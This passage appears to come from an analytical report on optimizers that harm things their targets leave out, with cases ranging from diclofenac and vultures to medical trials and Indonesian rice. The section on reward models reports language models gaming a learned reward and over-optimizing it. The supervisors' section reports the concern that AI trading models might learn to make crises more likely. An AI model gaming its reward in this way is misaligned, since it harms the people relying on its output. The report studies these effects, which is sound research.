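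If the pension schemes had made every sale at a 7 percent discount, they would have lost about £1.8 billion to the buyers. The actual loss on these sales was probably smaller, since the discount was usually below its peak. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said the Bank couldn't give a figure, according to Pensions Age's *£23bn sold by LDI funds amid 2022 volatility; pooled funds 'forced sellers'*. Pinter (2023) found in *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* that trading costs soared even for investors outside the pension and LDI sector.

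### What supervisors say about AI trading

Financial supervisors now worry that AI trading models could cause similar sales. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using such models might take similar positions and react in the same way under stress, which would amplify a shock. It also said a model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests for AI-driven market shocks.

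These are warnings, not findings about a crash that AI trading has already caused. In 1987, anyone who knew the insured total could have estimated the coming sales from a simple rule. A firm whose AI model has learned its own strategy may not know how much the model would sell after a 10 percent fall. A supervisor would need that number from every large firm to work out whether the market could absorb the combined sales.

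## Comparing the harm with the intended gain

Most of the cases so far have a figure for the harm or the gain, but few have both in the same unit. To calculate a harm ratio, a researcher has to choose a counterfactual, a period, a group of people and a unit, then estimate gain and harm by similar methods and report a range. Each choice can change the ratio a great deal, as the diclofenac case shows.

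### Choices to make before calculating

The simplest counterfactual is a herd given no painkiller. Meloxicam, the vulture-safe alternative, is a more demanding comparison, but it is one of the newer drugs of its type and may not have been available to Indian farmers in 1994. If so, an older painkiller might be the fairest comparison. Cuthbert, Dave and colleagues (2011) found in *Assessing the ongoing threat from veterinary non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* that almost half of the Indian pharmacies they surveyed sold analgin, which, like diclofenac, was cheaper than most rivals. Because nobody knew whether analgin poisoned vultures, a researcher could use it to estimate diclofenac's extra gain but not its extra harm.

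The period of comparison matters because a sick cow benefits within hours, while vultures take decades to recover. They start breeding at about five years old and lay only one or two eggs a year. If farmers had used diclofenac for 12 years and the extra deaths had continued for 30, the ratio of harm to gain for the whole episode would be 2.5 times the ratio for a single year.

Gain and harm should also cover the same people. Frank and Sudarshan estimated deaths in districts with 430 million people, but the available sales figures cover all of India, which had just over a billion. If farmers bought the drug in proportion to population, those districts received about 42 percent of the gain. The calculations below use the national gain, so they probably understate the ratio of harm to gain by a factor of about 2.4.

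The gain can be estimated by what farmers would pay for the drug, and the harm by what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Both are amounts people would pay, in US dollars, so they are reasonably comparable.

### What diclofenac was worth to farmers

Shortly before India banned veterinary use of the drug, the Ministry of Environment & Forests' *Action Plan for Vulture Conservation in India* (2006) estimated veterinary sales at 200 million rupees a year and the number of animals injected at about 10 million. At roughly 46 rupees to the dollar, that is $4.4 million a year, or 44 cents per animal. Farmers presumably thought the drug was worth at least its price, so sales are a lower bound on the gain.

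The true value was probably much higher. *In South Asia, it's cattle vs. vultures*, a news report by Ganguli from before the ban, quotes the biologist Rhys Green as saying that such a drug could get an injured animal back to giving milk or pulling a plough. If each treatment restored five days of work or milk worth 100 rupees a day, the gain would be about $11 per animal and $110 million a year. For an upper bound, suppose every treatment saved the life of a cow worth $300, which is a very generous assumption for a drug that relieves pain and fever.

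| Assumed value of a treatment | Gain per animal | Gain per year | Ratio, with harm of $69.4 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price farmers paid | $0.44 | $4.4 million | About 16,000 |
| Five days of work or milk | $11 | $110 million | About 630 |
| A cow's life | $300 | $3 billion | About 23 |

For the ratio to fall to 1, each treatment would have to be worth $6,940, many times the price of a cow.

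The gain is much smaller if the alternative to diclofenac is meloxicam. The Green Indian States Trust's *Preventing Diclofenac-caused Vulture Decline in India by Subsidizing Alternative Drugs* (2013) puts the cost of a treatment at 34 rupees for diclofenac and 50 for meloxicam. For 10 million animals, diclofenac would save about $3.5 million a year, making the ratio of harm to gain about 20,000. But diclofenac also works faster. If farmers valued that at a dollar per treatment, the gain would be $13.5 million and the ratio about 5,000.

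### How the value of a life and the number of deaths change the answer

The $69.4 billion depends on two uncertain numbers, the 104,386 deaths a year and the $665,000 assigned to each death. Published estimates of the value of a life in India range from about $150,000 to $2.1 million. The low figure comes from a survey of commuters in *The Value of Mortality Risk Reductions in Delhi, India*, and applies to those most exposed to traffic accidents. That figure is in dollars adjusted for India's lower prices, so it would be less than half as much at market exchange rates.

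Better death registration may also explain some of the recorded increase in deaths. The next table shows the harm ratio if the loss of vultures caused all, half or a tenth of the estimated deaths, with the gain fixed at $110 million a year.

| Share of the deaths caused by losing vultures | $150,000 per life | $665,000 per life | $2.1 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 140 | 630 | 2,000 |
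| 50% | 71 | 320 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 14 | 63 | 200 |

An earlier estimate, which counted only rabies, falls near the bottom of this range. *Counting the cost of vulture decline* (Markandya, Taylor and colleagues, 2008) estimated how the loss of vultures affected human health, and the Green Indian States Trust converts the result to between 71 and 78 billion rupees a year. That is $1.6 billion to $1.7 billion, which gives a ratio of about 15.

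The harm would also look smaller if we measured it by the cost of preventing it. Frank and Sudarshan calculate that incinerators for India's dead cows would cost about $768 million a year. The ministry put the cost of burying a carcass at about 400 rupees, which would come to $260 million a year for 30 million cows. The ratio of harm to gain would then be 7 with incineration or 2.4 with burial. But India did neither on a large scale, so these figures measure how cheaply it could have avoided the harm, not how large the harm was.

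The harm was therefore probably between ten and a few thousand times the gain. The ratio of harm to gain would fall below 1 only if we combined the most generous estimate of the gain with the lowest estimate of the harm. It would be about 0.5 if every treatment saved a cow, only a tenth of the deaths were due to the loss of vultures, and a life was worth $150,000.

### The other cases side by side

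Few of the other cases allow a calculation like this. The table gives a number or a bound where the evidence supports one.

| Case | Gain on the target | Harm through omitted variables | Harm ratio | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diclofenac for cattle | About $110 million a year, within a range of $4 million to $3 billion | $1.6 billion to $220 billion a year | Probably 14 to 2,000 | Good on the cause, weak on the number of deaths |
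| Indonesia's rice programme | About 25 million tonnes a year | 1.2 million tonnes in 1985–86 | About 0.05 of one year's gain; unknown for insecticide alone | Rough |
| DDT sprayed indoors | Far less malaria | Possible cancers | Probably well below 1 | Good on the gain, weak on the harm |
| DDT used on farms | Larger harvests, not measured | Loss of birds of prey | None possible | Strong on birds |
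| Spraying in Borneo | Less malaria | Cats killed and food lost to rats | Probably far below 1 | Weak |
| Encainide and flecainide | Extra heartbeats suppressed | Deaths up from 3.5% to 8.3% | Above 1 | Strong |
| Torcetrapib | HDL up 72% | Deaths up from 0.8% to 1.2% | Above 1 | Strong |
| Cotton in the Aral Sea basin | Harvest roughly doubled | Salt dust, a harsher climate and illness | None possible | Strong on the lost water, weak on health |
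| Rice in Punjab | About 10 million tonnes a year | About 7 km³ of groundwater a year | None possible | Strong on the lost water |
| Sandeel fishing near Shetland | The last 20% of the catch | About half of the remaining tern chicks | Above or below 1, depending on the value of the birds | A model with field data |
| Engagement-ranked feeds | More engagement and advertising revenue | Slightly more polarization than with redesigned feeds | None possible | Randomized, but the effect is small and uncertain |
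| Care-management score | Accurate cost predictions | Sicker patients passed over | None possible | Strong on who was selected |
| Portfolio insurance in 1987 | Most funds stayed above their floors | Part of the crash | None possible | Disputed |
| UK pension hedges in 2022 | Protection against falling interest rates | Up to £1.8 billion on forced sales, plus wider disruption | None possible | Strong on prices |

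Rent software is missing because higher rents may have been part of its target.

The heart drugs' ratios are above 1, even though nobody assigned a value to a steadier heartbeat. The investigators counted all deaths, so their results already combine any lives the drugs saved with the deaths they caused. If a drug did some good but its net effect was harmful, its ratio must be above 1. If it did no good, there is no gain to divide by and the ratio is undefined.

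For engagement ranking, dividing a figure for polarization by the platform's advertising revenue would mean very little, because there is no accepted price for one degree of warmth toward the other party. Revenue also isn't the same as the gain to society, because it leaves out what users get from the platform and includes money that advertisers might have spent elsewhere. A researcher could instead report the two amounts separately and let readers decide how much revenue a degree is worth.

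Averaging the ratios we do have would be a mistake. Diclofenac would determine the result almost by itself, and most of the cases are in the table because something went wrong.

### Damage across whole industries

National accounts avoid this problem because they include every industry. In *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011) estimated how much damage each US industry caused through air pollution. They used a model to calculate the damage from one more ton of each pollutant, then multiplied that by the industry's emissions. The accounts value other products the same way, by multiplying price by quantity.

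The Conversable Economist's *Costs of Air Pollution in the U.S.* (2011) describes a comparison of pollution damage with value added, which is an industry's sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services. It reports that the total damage from six pollutants in 2002 was $182 billion, or 1.7 percent of an economy of about $10.5 trillion.

The damage exceeded value added in solid waste combustion, sewage treatment, stone quarrying, marinas, and oil-fired and coal-fired power plants. For coal power, the largest source of damage, the ratio of damage to value added ranged from 0.8 to 5.6 depending on the assumptions, so even in this well-studied industry we can't be certain that the ratio is above 1.

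Value added also understates the gain in some industries. A sewage plant's value added reflects what customers or taxpayers pay for it, but not the diseases it prevents. People would pay much more than their electricity bills to avoid living without power. A ratio above 1 is therefore a strong reason to cut an industry's emissions, but not enough reason to close it.

Muller later applied the same method to 2002, 2005 and 2008. Tschofen, Azevedo and Muller extended the accounts in *Fine particulate matter damages and value added in the US economy* (2019). They found that damage fell by more than 20 percent between 2008 and 2014. Four sectors that produced less than a fifth of GDP caused about three quarters of the damage.

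Estimated carbon damage is similarly concentrated. Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer, in *Mandatory disclosure would reveal corporate carbon damages* (2023), multiplied each company's direct emissions by $190 a ton and divided the result by its operating profit. The average across nearly 15,000 public companies was 44 percent, but Chicago Booth reports that the median was closer to 4 percent. Four industries caused nearly 90 percent of the damage, according to Insurance Journal's *How Much Would Carbon Damage Cost if Corporations Paid for Their Emissions?* (2023). The Hill reports that the damage from the power industry was around seven times its annual profit.

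These ratios are proportional to the price of carbon. At $51 a ton, which US agencies used in 2021, the average would be about 12 percent of profit. Profit is a narrower measure of gain than value added because it leaves out wages, so the carbon ratios aren't comparable with those for air pollution.

A company's emissions figures don't show what would happen without the company. The economist Paul Romer gave the Associated Press (2023) the example of his move from New York to Boston. The moving company's emissions count against it, but if it went out of business, he would drive his belongings himself and total emissions would stay the same. Compared with that alternative, the company's harm is close to zero.

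Most of this damage was known but unpriced. Engineers and regulators knew that coal smoke was dangerous, and companies have known about climate change for decades, so these are mainly omissions of the third grade. Each set of accounts covers only one type of harm, so neither would include harm like diclofenac's effect on vultures. But both cover clean and dirty industries, and they suggest that harm is usually small compared with the gain and occasionally much larger. Unforeseen harms may well be just as concentrated, although their average size could be quite different.

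### When one case causes most of the harm

The average and the typical case can be far apart when harm is this concentrated. Suppose 100 interventions have equal gains. Ninety-five have a harm ratio of 0.05, four have a ratio of 0.5, and one has a ratio of 20. The median is 0.05, but the mean is

(95 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 20) / 100 ≈ 0.27.

The single worst case causes 75 percent of all the harm.

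The more useful figure depends on the decision. Someone judging whether a particular intervention is likely to be a net loss can use the fact that 99 of the 100 are not. For a government that approves all 100, the mean matters more because it determines the total harm.

The mean is hard to estimate from a small sample. A researcher who picks 10 of these interventions at random has a 90 percent chance of missing the worst one, and will then typically estimate a mean of about 0.07. If the sample includes the worst one, the estimate will be about 2.1. Neither is close to the actual mean of 0.27. If gains differ, the researcher should also divide total harm by total gain, since a simple average gives a tiny project the same weight as a national one.

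### Benefits that the target left out

Effects outside the target can also be beneficial. Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz argued in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002) that American regulators and courts had paid much more attention to the new risks a regulation might create than to its side benefits. A fuel-economy standard, for example, might lead manufacturers to build lighter cars that protect passengers less well, but it also reduces air pollution. Rascoff and Revesz saw no good reason to look for only one kind of side effect, and thought doing so made regulation look worse than it was.

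The American acid-rain programme had large side benefits. In 1990 Congress limited sulphur dioxide from power plants, mainly to protect lakes and forests, but the gas also forms fine particles that people inhale. Chestnut and Mills, in *A fresh look at the benefits and costs of the US acid rain program* (2005), estimated benefits of $122 billion a year by 2010, against costs of about $3 billion. Almost all the benefits came from better health, mostly through fewer early deaths.

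The 1990 law mentioned public health, but two of the most influential studies linking fine particles to deaths appeared only in 1993 and 1995, so lawmakers had little idea how large the health benefit would be. Chestnut and Mills could price only a few of the gains to lakes, and these came to less than $1 billion. If protecting lakes was the target, the harm ratio was below −100. Pricing the rest of the gains to lakes and forests would bring the ratio closer to zero.

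Counting side benefits has its own problems. When the Environmental Protection Agency limited mercury from power plants in 2011, it valued the benefits of lower mercury at $4 million to $6 million a year, and the benefits of the resulting fall in fine particles at $37 billion to $90 billion. Critics objected that the case for a mercury rule shouldn't depend on particles that other rules already covered. They were right to the extent that those rules would have removed the same particles anyway, since the mercury rule didn't cause that part of the benefit. Any further fall in particles should count, because it improves people's health regardless of the rule's purpose.

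Optimizers have already produced smaller unintended benefits. Pricing software lowered rents in a recession, and a child-protection score in Colorado reduced hospital admissions for injuries, an outcome its developers had not trained it to predict. Such benefits rarely become well known, and researchers have less reason to investigate them because nobody complains. A few large ones could change the average a lot. If one of the 95 interventions with a ratio of 0.05 had a ratio of −20 instead, the mean for all 100 would fall from 0.27 to 0.07, while the median would stay at 0.05.

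## Testing whether harm grows with the intensity of optimization

A harm ratio describes an intervention at one intensity, such as a particular dose, strictness of goal, or spraying frequency. If harm grows faster than the gain, an intervention that is worthwhile today could become a net loss at a higher intensity. There is a mathematical argument that harm should grow faster, and a few experiments have varied the intensity while keeping almost everything else the same.

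### What the theorem requires

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes. People always prefer more of each, but resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all rise forever. An optimizer's target includes only some of them, and the optimizer keeps improving that target in any feasible way.

They prove that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the target ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources that the optimizer could use to raise an attribute in the target. The target would then not be at its maximum, so the process would not have settled down.

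Suppose people value two goods, x and y. Their total value is √x + √y, x + y can't exceed 10, and the target includes only x. The world starts with 3 units of x and 5 of y.

| x | y | Total value | Gain on the target | Harm | Harm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3.97 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.24 | 0.97 |
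| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 1.43 | 2.24 | 1.56 |

The first 2 units of extra x use spare resources and do no harm. After that, each extra unit of x reduces y by one unit. Each new unit of x is worth less than the one before, while each lost unit of y is worth more.

At 9 units of x, the harm ratio for the whole intervention is still just below 1. But moving from 5 units to 9 adds 0.76 to the target and 1.24 to the harm, so the ratio for that step is 1.6. Someone deciding whether to increase x further needs the ratio for the next step, not the ratio for the whole intervention.

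Driving y to its minimum doesn't always cause a net loss. If the world had started with 3 units of x and 1 of y, its value would have been 2.73, and ending at 3.16 would be an improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two further conditions to guarantee a loss. First, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or worth less than any level people might choose as acceptable. Diminishing returns, as in the example, are one common reason for this. Second, at least one attribute outside the target must be able to fall far enough. Optimizing any incomplete target will then eventually push total value below the chosen level.

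A result can fall short of the best one without being harmful. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call a result harmful if it leaves the world worse than it would have been with no optimizer, which is also the baseline for the harm ratio. So 9 units of x is wasteful but still beneficial, while 10 is harmful. They reserve "catastrophic" for outcomes that fall much of the way from that baseline to the value of a world unrelated to what people want, so a robot that knocks over a vase does harm but doesn't cause a catastrophe.

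The theorem fits some of the earlier cases better than others. In the Aral Sea basin, water that evaporated from a cotton field could not reach the sea, so the target and the omitted variable competed directly. Diclofenac is different because the vultures' deaths were a by-product of the treatment and did not benefit farmers. The proof gives no reason to expect that kind of harm to keep growing.

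### When a faulty measure stops helping

Goodhart's law is the related idea that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. They show that the effect of choosing options with ever higher M depends on how common extreme errors are.

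Suppose an employer picks applicants by a test score that equals ability plus an error. If ability and error both follow a bell curve, raising the cutoff keeps raising the average ability of the people who pass. But if a few scores contain enormous recording errors, most of the highest scores will be mistakes. When the errors are unrelated to ability, the people with those scores have about average ability, so a very high cutoff is useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart effect. In a strong Goodhart effect, raising the cutoff makes the result worse, as it would if the least able applicants got the largest errors.

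Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to depend on the goal. When both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, the average goal above a high cutoff m is approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m,

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, each extra point on the cutoff brings about 0.8 points of ability. Among the people above the cutoff, the correlation between score and ability shrinks towards zero, yet average ability keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this effect benign. They also construct a case in which extreme errors are common and tend to accompany low values of the goal. There, the average goal falls to its minimum as the cutoff rises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that if the goal has no minimum, the loss can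 grow without limit.

The dependence also matters for omitted variables. If an omitted harm is unrelated to the measured gain, choosing options with larger gains leaves the harm unchanged on average, so total value rises. Harder selection does more damage only when the options with the largest gains also tend to be the most harmful. Determining whether that is true of drugs, pesticides or irrigation schemes requires evidence about those industries, because it can't be derived mathematically.

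### Reward models under pressure

AI developers have tested over-optimization directly. They often train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and then adjust a language model to score well on it. Here, intensity means how far the adjusted model's behaviour departs from the original's, which researchers measure with KL divergence.

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a second, fixed model in place of human judges to measure quality. Its score first rose with the square root of this divergence and then fell, although the reward model's score kept improving.

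Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the amount of training data. They used preferences from a 70-billion-parameter model to train smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had each one choose the best of up to 8,192 answers to a question. The highest true quality that each reward model could reach grew roughly as √log(M), where M is now the number of comparisons. By that formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable improvement by only about 40 percent. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, but both formulas imply that quality rises slowly with more data.

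The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization but helps less each time. It also cites a proof that, for a broad class of methods that select among several answers, results inevitably improve at first and then decline.

These experiments are better evidence than most of the field cases because researchers could vary the intensity of optimization over a wide range while keeping everything else the same. However, they mostly test errors in measuring quality, and may not reveal harm that the judging model also fails to detect.

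Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a very capable AI system that fully optimizes a fixed objective based on outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. But they also prove that some objective containing very little information can improve on the starting point if the system optimizes it only to a limited degree. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

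The proof of catastrophe assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, or at least of those outside its cluster. This is a strong assumption, since people who dislike one kind of blackout probably dislike most kinds. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most reward hacking described so far has been benign.

### Trials that varied the strictness of a goal

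Some medical trials have randomly assigned patients to a strict or a standard goal for the same measurement. Unlike most trials with surrogate endpoints, they show what happens when doctors try harder to change a measurement, and they also record deaths and serious illness.

*Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports results from the ACCORD trial, which studied 10,251 patients at high risk of heart disease. One group aimed to bring HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, below 6.0 percent, and the other aimed for 7.0 to 7.9 percent. After a year, their median levels were 6.4 and 7.5 percent. The investigators stopped the strict treatment after an average of 3.5 years because more patients in that group had died. Their risk of death at any given time was about 22 percent higher (hazard ratio 1.22, 95 percent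 confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths together were slightly less common in the strict group, but chance could explain that difference.

Nobody found a clear cause of the extra deaths. Dangerously low blood sugar was more common under the strict goal, but NEJM Journal Watch reports that it accounted for few of the deaths. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* reports that two other trials of strict blood-sugar goals found no significant change in deaths. In one, ADVANCE, strictly treated patients reached the same 6.4 percent as in ACCORD, and their death rate was 7 percent lower than the comparison group's, a difference that could be due to chance. Severe episodes of low blood sugar affected 2.7 percent of them, compared with 16.2 percent of strictly treated patients in ACCORD. A level of 6.4 percent is therefore probably not dangerous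 in itself, and the harm may depend on how doctors reach it and in which patients.

*Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, a later reanalysis of ACCORD, adjusts for patients who switched treatments and finds a benefit rather than a harm. That result depends on assumptions about why patients switched, so the original comparison of the randomized groups remains the stronger evidence.

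The CHOIR trial, reported in *Correction of anemia with epoetin alfa in chronic kidney disease*, tested two targets for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Doctors gave 1,432 patients with kidney disease and anaemia the same drug, aiming for 13.5 grams per decilitre in one group and 11.3 in the other. In the higher-target group, 17.5 percent of patients died, had a heart attack or stroke, or were admitted to hospital with heart failure, compared with 13.5 percent in the lower-target group. Quality of life improved about equally in both groups.

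The TREAT trial (Pfeffer, Burdmann and colleagues, 2009, *A trial of darbepoetin alfa in type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease*) compared darbepoetin, given to raise haemoglobin to about 13 g/dL, with a placebo. Patients in the placebo group received darbepoetin only if their haemoglobin fell below 9 g/dL. Deaths and cardiovascular events combined did not differ significantly between the groups, but strokes nearly doubled with darbepoetin. The drug also reduced the number of patients who needed blood transfusions from 496 to 297 and relieved fatigue a little. Calculating a harm ratio would therefore require someone to weigh 48 extra strokes against 199 fewer patients needing transfusions.

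In both the haemoglobin and the blood-sugar trials, the stricter goal required more treatment. In the haemoglobin trials, complications were most common among patients who responded poorly to the drugs. Doctors tend to give such patients higher doses, so the dose, rather than the haemoglobin level, may have caused the complications.

SPRINT had the opposite result. Doctors treated 9,361 patients at increased cardiovascular risk but without diabetes, aiming for a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) below 120 in some and below 140 in the others. *Final Report of a Trial of Intensive versus Standard Blood-Pressure Control* (2021) gives death rates of 1.06 percent a year with the 120 target and 1.41 percent with the 140 target, a reduction of about a quarter.

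| Trial | Less intensive goal | More intensive goal | Result with the less intensive goal | Result with the more intensive goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD | HbA1c of 7.0–7.9% | HbA1c below 6.0% | 203 deaths | 257 deaths |
| CHOIR | Haemoglobin of 11.3 g/dl | Haemoglobin of 13.5 g/dl | 97 deaths or serious events | 125 deaths or serious events |
| TREAT | Placebo unless haemoglobin fell below 9 g/dl | Haemoglobin of about 13 g/dl | 53 strokes | 101 strokes |
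| SPRINT | Blood pressure below 140 | Blood pressure below 120 | 1.41% died each year | 1.06% died each year |

The strict goal in SPRINT improved the overall result, but some harms grew with intensity. Fainting, very low blood pressure and sudden kidney injury all became more common. An investigator who had measured only kidney function would have wrongly concluded that the strict goal was worse overall.

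Like the other well-known cases, these trials can't show how often strict goals backfire. Investigators also stopped ACCORD's strict treatment and SPRINT early, and trials stopped early because of a striking difference tend to overestimate it.

### Insecticide rates and repeated sprays

The closest field test of intensity outside medicine took place in Philippine rice fields. In *Rates and effect of resurgence-inducing insecticides on populations of Nilaparvata lugens*, Heinrichs, Reissig and colleagues (1982) applied several insecticides at different rates between 1978 and 1980 and counted brown planthoppers and their predators. Five insecticides increased planthopper numbers, while a sixth, ethylan, controlled them. For decamethrin and methyl parathion, the increase was greatest at high rates. High rates of decamethrin also reduced the predators most, which supports the idea that planthoppers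 multiply when their predators die.

This is good evidence that a higher dose can do more harm through an omitted variable, but it doesn't tell us about insecticides in general, since, according to the title, the researchers were studying products that cause resurgence.

A later experiment seems to contradict it. In *Compatibility of Insecticides with Rice Resistance to Planthoppers*, Horgan and Peñalver-Cruz (2022) treated potted rice with one of seven insecticides, one, two or three times. None caused a significant resurgence of planthoppers, which were scarcest after three applications. But repeated use of deltamethrin, the current name for decamethrin, tended to increase their numbers on a resistant variety.

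However, the researchers grew the plants in a screenhouse to keep natural enemies out, so the experiment did not test the usual cause of resurgence, which is that spraying kills the pest's predators. The timing of the sprays also differed. Plants with one application received it 20 days before the first planthoppers arrived, while plants with three received two of them later. The low numbers after three applications may therefore reflect how recently the plants were sprayed as well as how often.

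### How to read a dose-response curve

A dose-response curve shows how an effect changes with intensity. For harm to things the optimizer's model left out, the curve is often not a straight line, so data from low intensities can miss a threshold. In the Aral Sea basin, for example, irrigation expanded for decades before the sea began to shrink.

Harm can also stop growing. Once most of India's vultures were dead, more diclofenac could kill few others. Treating twice as many cattle in 2005 would have roughly doubled the gain and added little harm, so the harm ratio would have fallen. That lower ratio would not have meant the drug was safer for a country that still had its vultures.

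Harm can rise and then fall as optimization intensifies. In the resurgence model described earlier, moderate spraying leaves more pests than no spraying, but very heavy spraying leaves fewer. Intensity can also mean the number of users instead of what each one does. In 1987, one fund selling shares as prices fell was harmless, but many funds following the same rule could move the market.

An experiment with only two levels of optimization can't reveal any of these shapes. In the example with two goods, total value is almost the same at 3 units of x as at 9, and clearly lower at 9 than at 5. Neither comparison shows where the peak is. Researchers need at least three levels, preferably including one with no optimization, and should measure both the gain and the harm at each.

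Building a curve from cases that differ in other ways is a mistake. ACCORD and SPRINT both compared strict goals with standard ones, but they used different drugs to control different measurements in different patients, so ranking their results by strictness would not show the effect of strictness. Even the same goal can give different results in different patients. Earlier research on a blood-pressure goal below 120 in people with diabetes had found no significant reduction in major cardiovascular events overall.

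The same mistake is possible within a single trial. Journal Watch reports that ACCORD's extra deaths occurred only in strictly treated patients with certain average blood-sugar levels during treatment. But the investigators randomly assigned patients to a blood-sugar goal, not to the level they reached. Patients whose blood sugar is hard to control may already be sicker, just as farmers who spray most may be the ones with the worst pests.

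### How far the evidence supports the theorem

The trials confirm that pushing a target harder can turn a benefit into a loss, but they don't show that this usually happens at the intensities people actually use. The theorem predicts eventual harm without specifying when it begins, so neither SPRINT nor any other trial at ordinary intensities could refute it. A much stricter goal than SPRINT's would certainly have done harm, because blood pressure can't fall forever without killing the patient.

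The trials also provide little support for the theorem's mechanism. ACCORD and CHOIR found more harm with stricter goals, but nobody has shown that this happened because blood sugar or haemoglobin competed with survival for a limited resource. Competition is much clearer with water and fish. In the fishing model described earlier, predators lose food faster and faster as the catch nears its maximum. But no one has randomly assigned whole seas or river basins to different quotas, so the evidence for accelerating harm comes mainly from models.

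The reward-model experiments are the most relevant evidence for AI systems, and they support the broader prediction that outcomes improve at first but eventually get worse as optimization increases. They don't show how much damage an AI system would do to a power grid or a fishery. To estimate that, researchers would have to measure the omitted effects at several levels of optimization, and an unusually capable system might optimize well beyond any level they had tested.

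## Judging repairs that add the missing variable to the target

Once people learn that an optimizer is harming something its target left out, they can add a measure of that thing to the target, replace the target, limit the optimizer, or withdraw it. The earlier cases include all four. Some redesigned social media feeds added civility to the ranking, and retraining a care algorithm on illness instead of cost replaced its target. RealPage's settlement limited the data its software could use, and India tried to withdraw diclofenac from cattle.

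To judge a repair, we need to know whether the neglected variable improved, whether performance on the original target got worse, whether a new harm appeared, and whether the repair lasted.

### When nobody can measure the missing variable

Adding a missing variable to the target requires measuring it, which is often impossible. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what an employer should do in that case. One of their examples is a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover.

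Suppose the tests measure basic skills accurately and nothing measures the rest. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best bonus for an extra hour spent on basic skills is

bonus = v₁ − k × v₂,

where v₁ is the value of that hour to the school, v₂ is the value of an hour of other teaching, and k is how many hours of other teaching the teacher gives up for it. If v₁ is $30, v₂ is $40 and k is 0.5, the best bonus is $10. A school that ignored the other teaching would pay $30. At k = 0.75 the best bonus is zero, and above that the school should discourage extra work on basic skills.

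They also describe a case where any bonus is a mistake. A builder is happy to work ten hours a day for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the hours are divided between speed and care. The homeowner can measure only speed. The value of a day's work is the hours spent on speed multiplied by the hours spent on care. With a fixed wage, the homeowner can ask for five hours of each and get 5 × 5 = 25. With even a tiny bonus for speed, the builder spends all ten hours on it, and the work is worth 10 × 0 = 0.

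Real builders usually care about their reputation, so the effect would be weaker. Software doesn't get tired, but the same reasoning applies when the target and the neglected variable compete for something limited, such as places in a feed. If nobody can measure what is being lost, optimizing less hard may be the best available repair.

### Indonesia's rice after 1986

Indonesia withdrew many of the insecticides that had helped cause its planthopper outbreaks. In 1986 President Suharto banned 57 formulations of 28 pesticides and began to phase out subsidies that had reached more than $150 million a year. The government first tried to teach farmers other methods of pest control through its existing network of advisers. According to Thorburn, the effort used up its whole budget in seven months and reached less than a tenth of the 10,300 farmers it was meant to reach.

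It started again in 1989 with field schools. About 25 farmers met weekly for a season to count pests and predators, and often compared a plot sprayed on the official schedule with one they managed themselves. Farmers who attended cut their spraying from 2.8 times a season to less than once, and their yields were slightly higher than other farmers'.

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Removal of pesticide subsidies* reports that pesticide applications halved nationally while rice production grew by three million tonnes over four years. Each year, ending the subsidies saved over $100 million and the training cost about $5 million. The growth in production is weak evidence that the repair helped the crop, because harvests had been rising for decades. But it suggests farmers could spray half as much without a large loss.

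A possible new harm appeared in 1990, when an insect called the white stemborer destroyed 186,000 tonnes of rice, about 0.4 percent of the annual harvest. Pisani (1990) reported for Reuters that ministers were reconsidering the ban. A pesticide company's research manager said the banned chemicals worked best against advanced infestations. Specialists in the programme blamed insecticides that farmers were still using, partly because state bank loans included them.

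Eventually, villagers and schoolchildren collected the insect's eggs by hand. Farmers later discovered that the moths emerged after the first heavy rain and died within a week if they found no young rice, so they delayed planting their seedbeds. Less than 5 percent of the local crop was then infested, compared with 25 percent in neighbouring areas.

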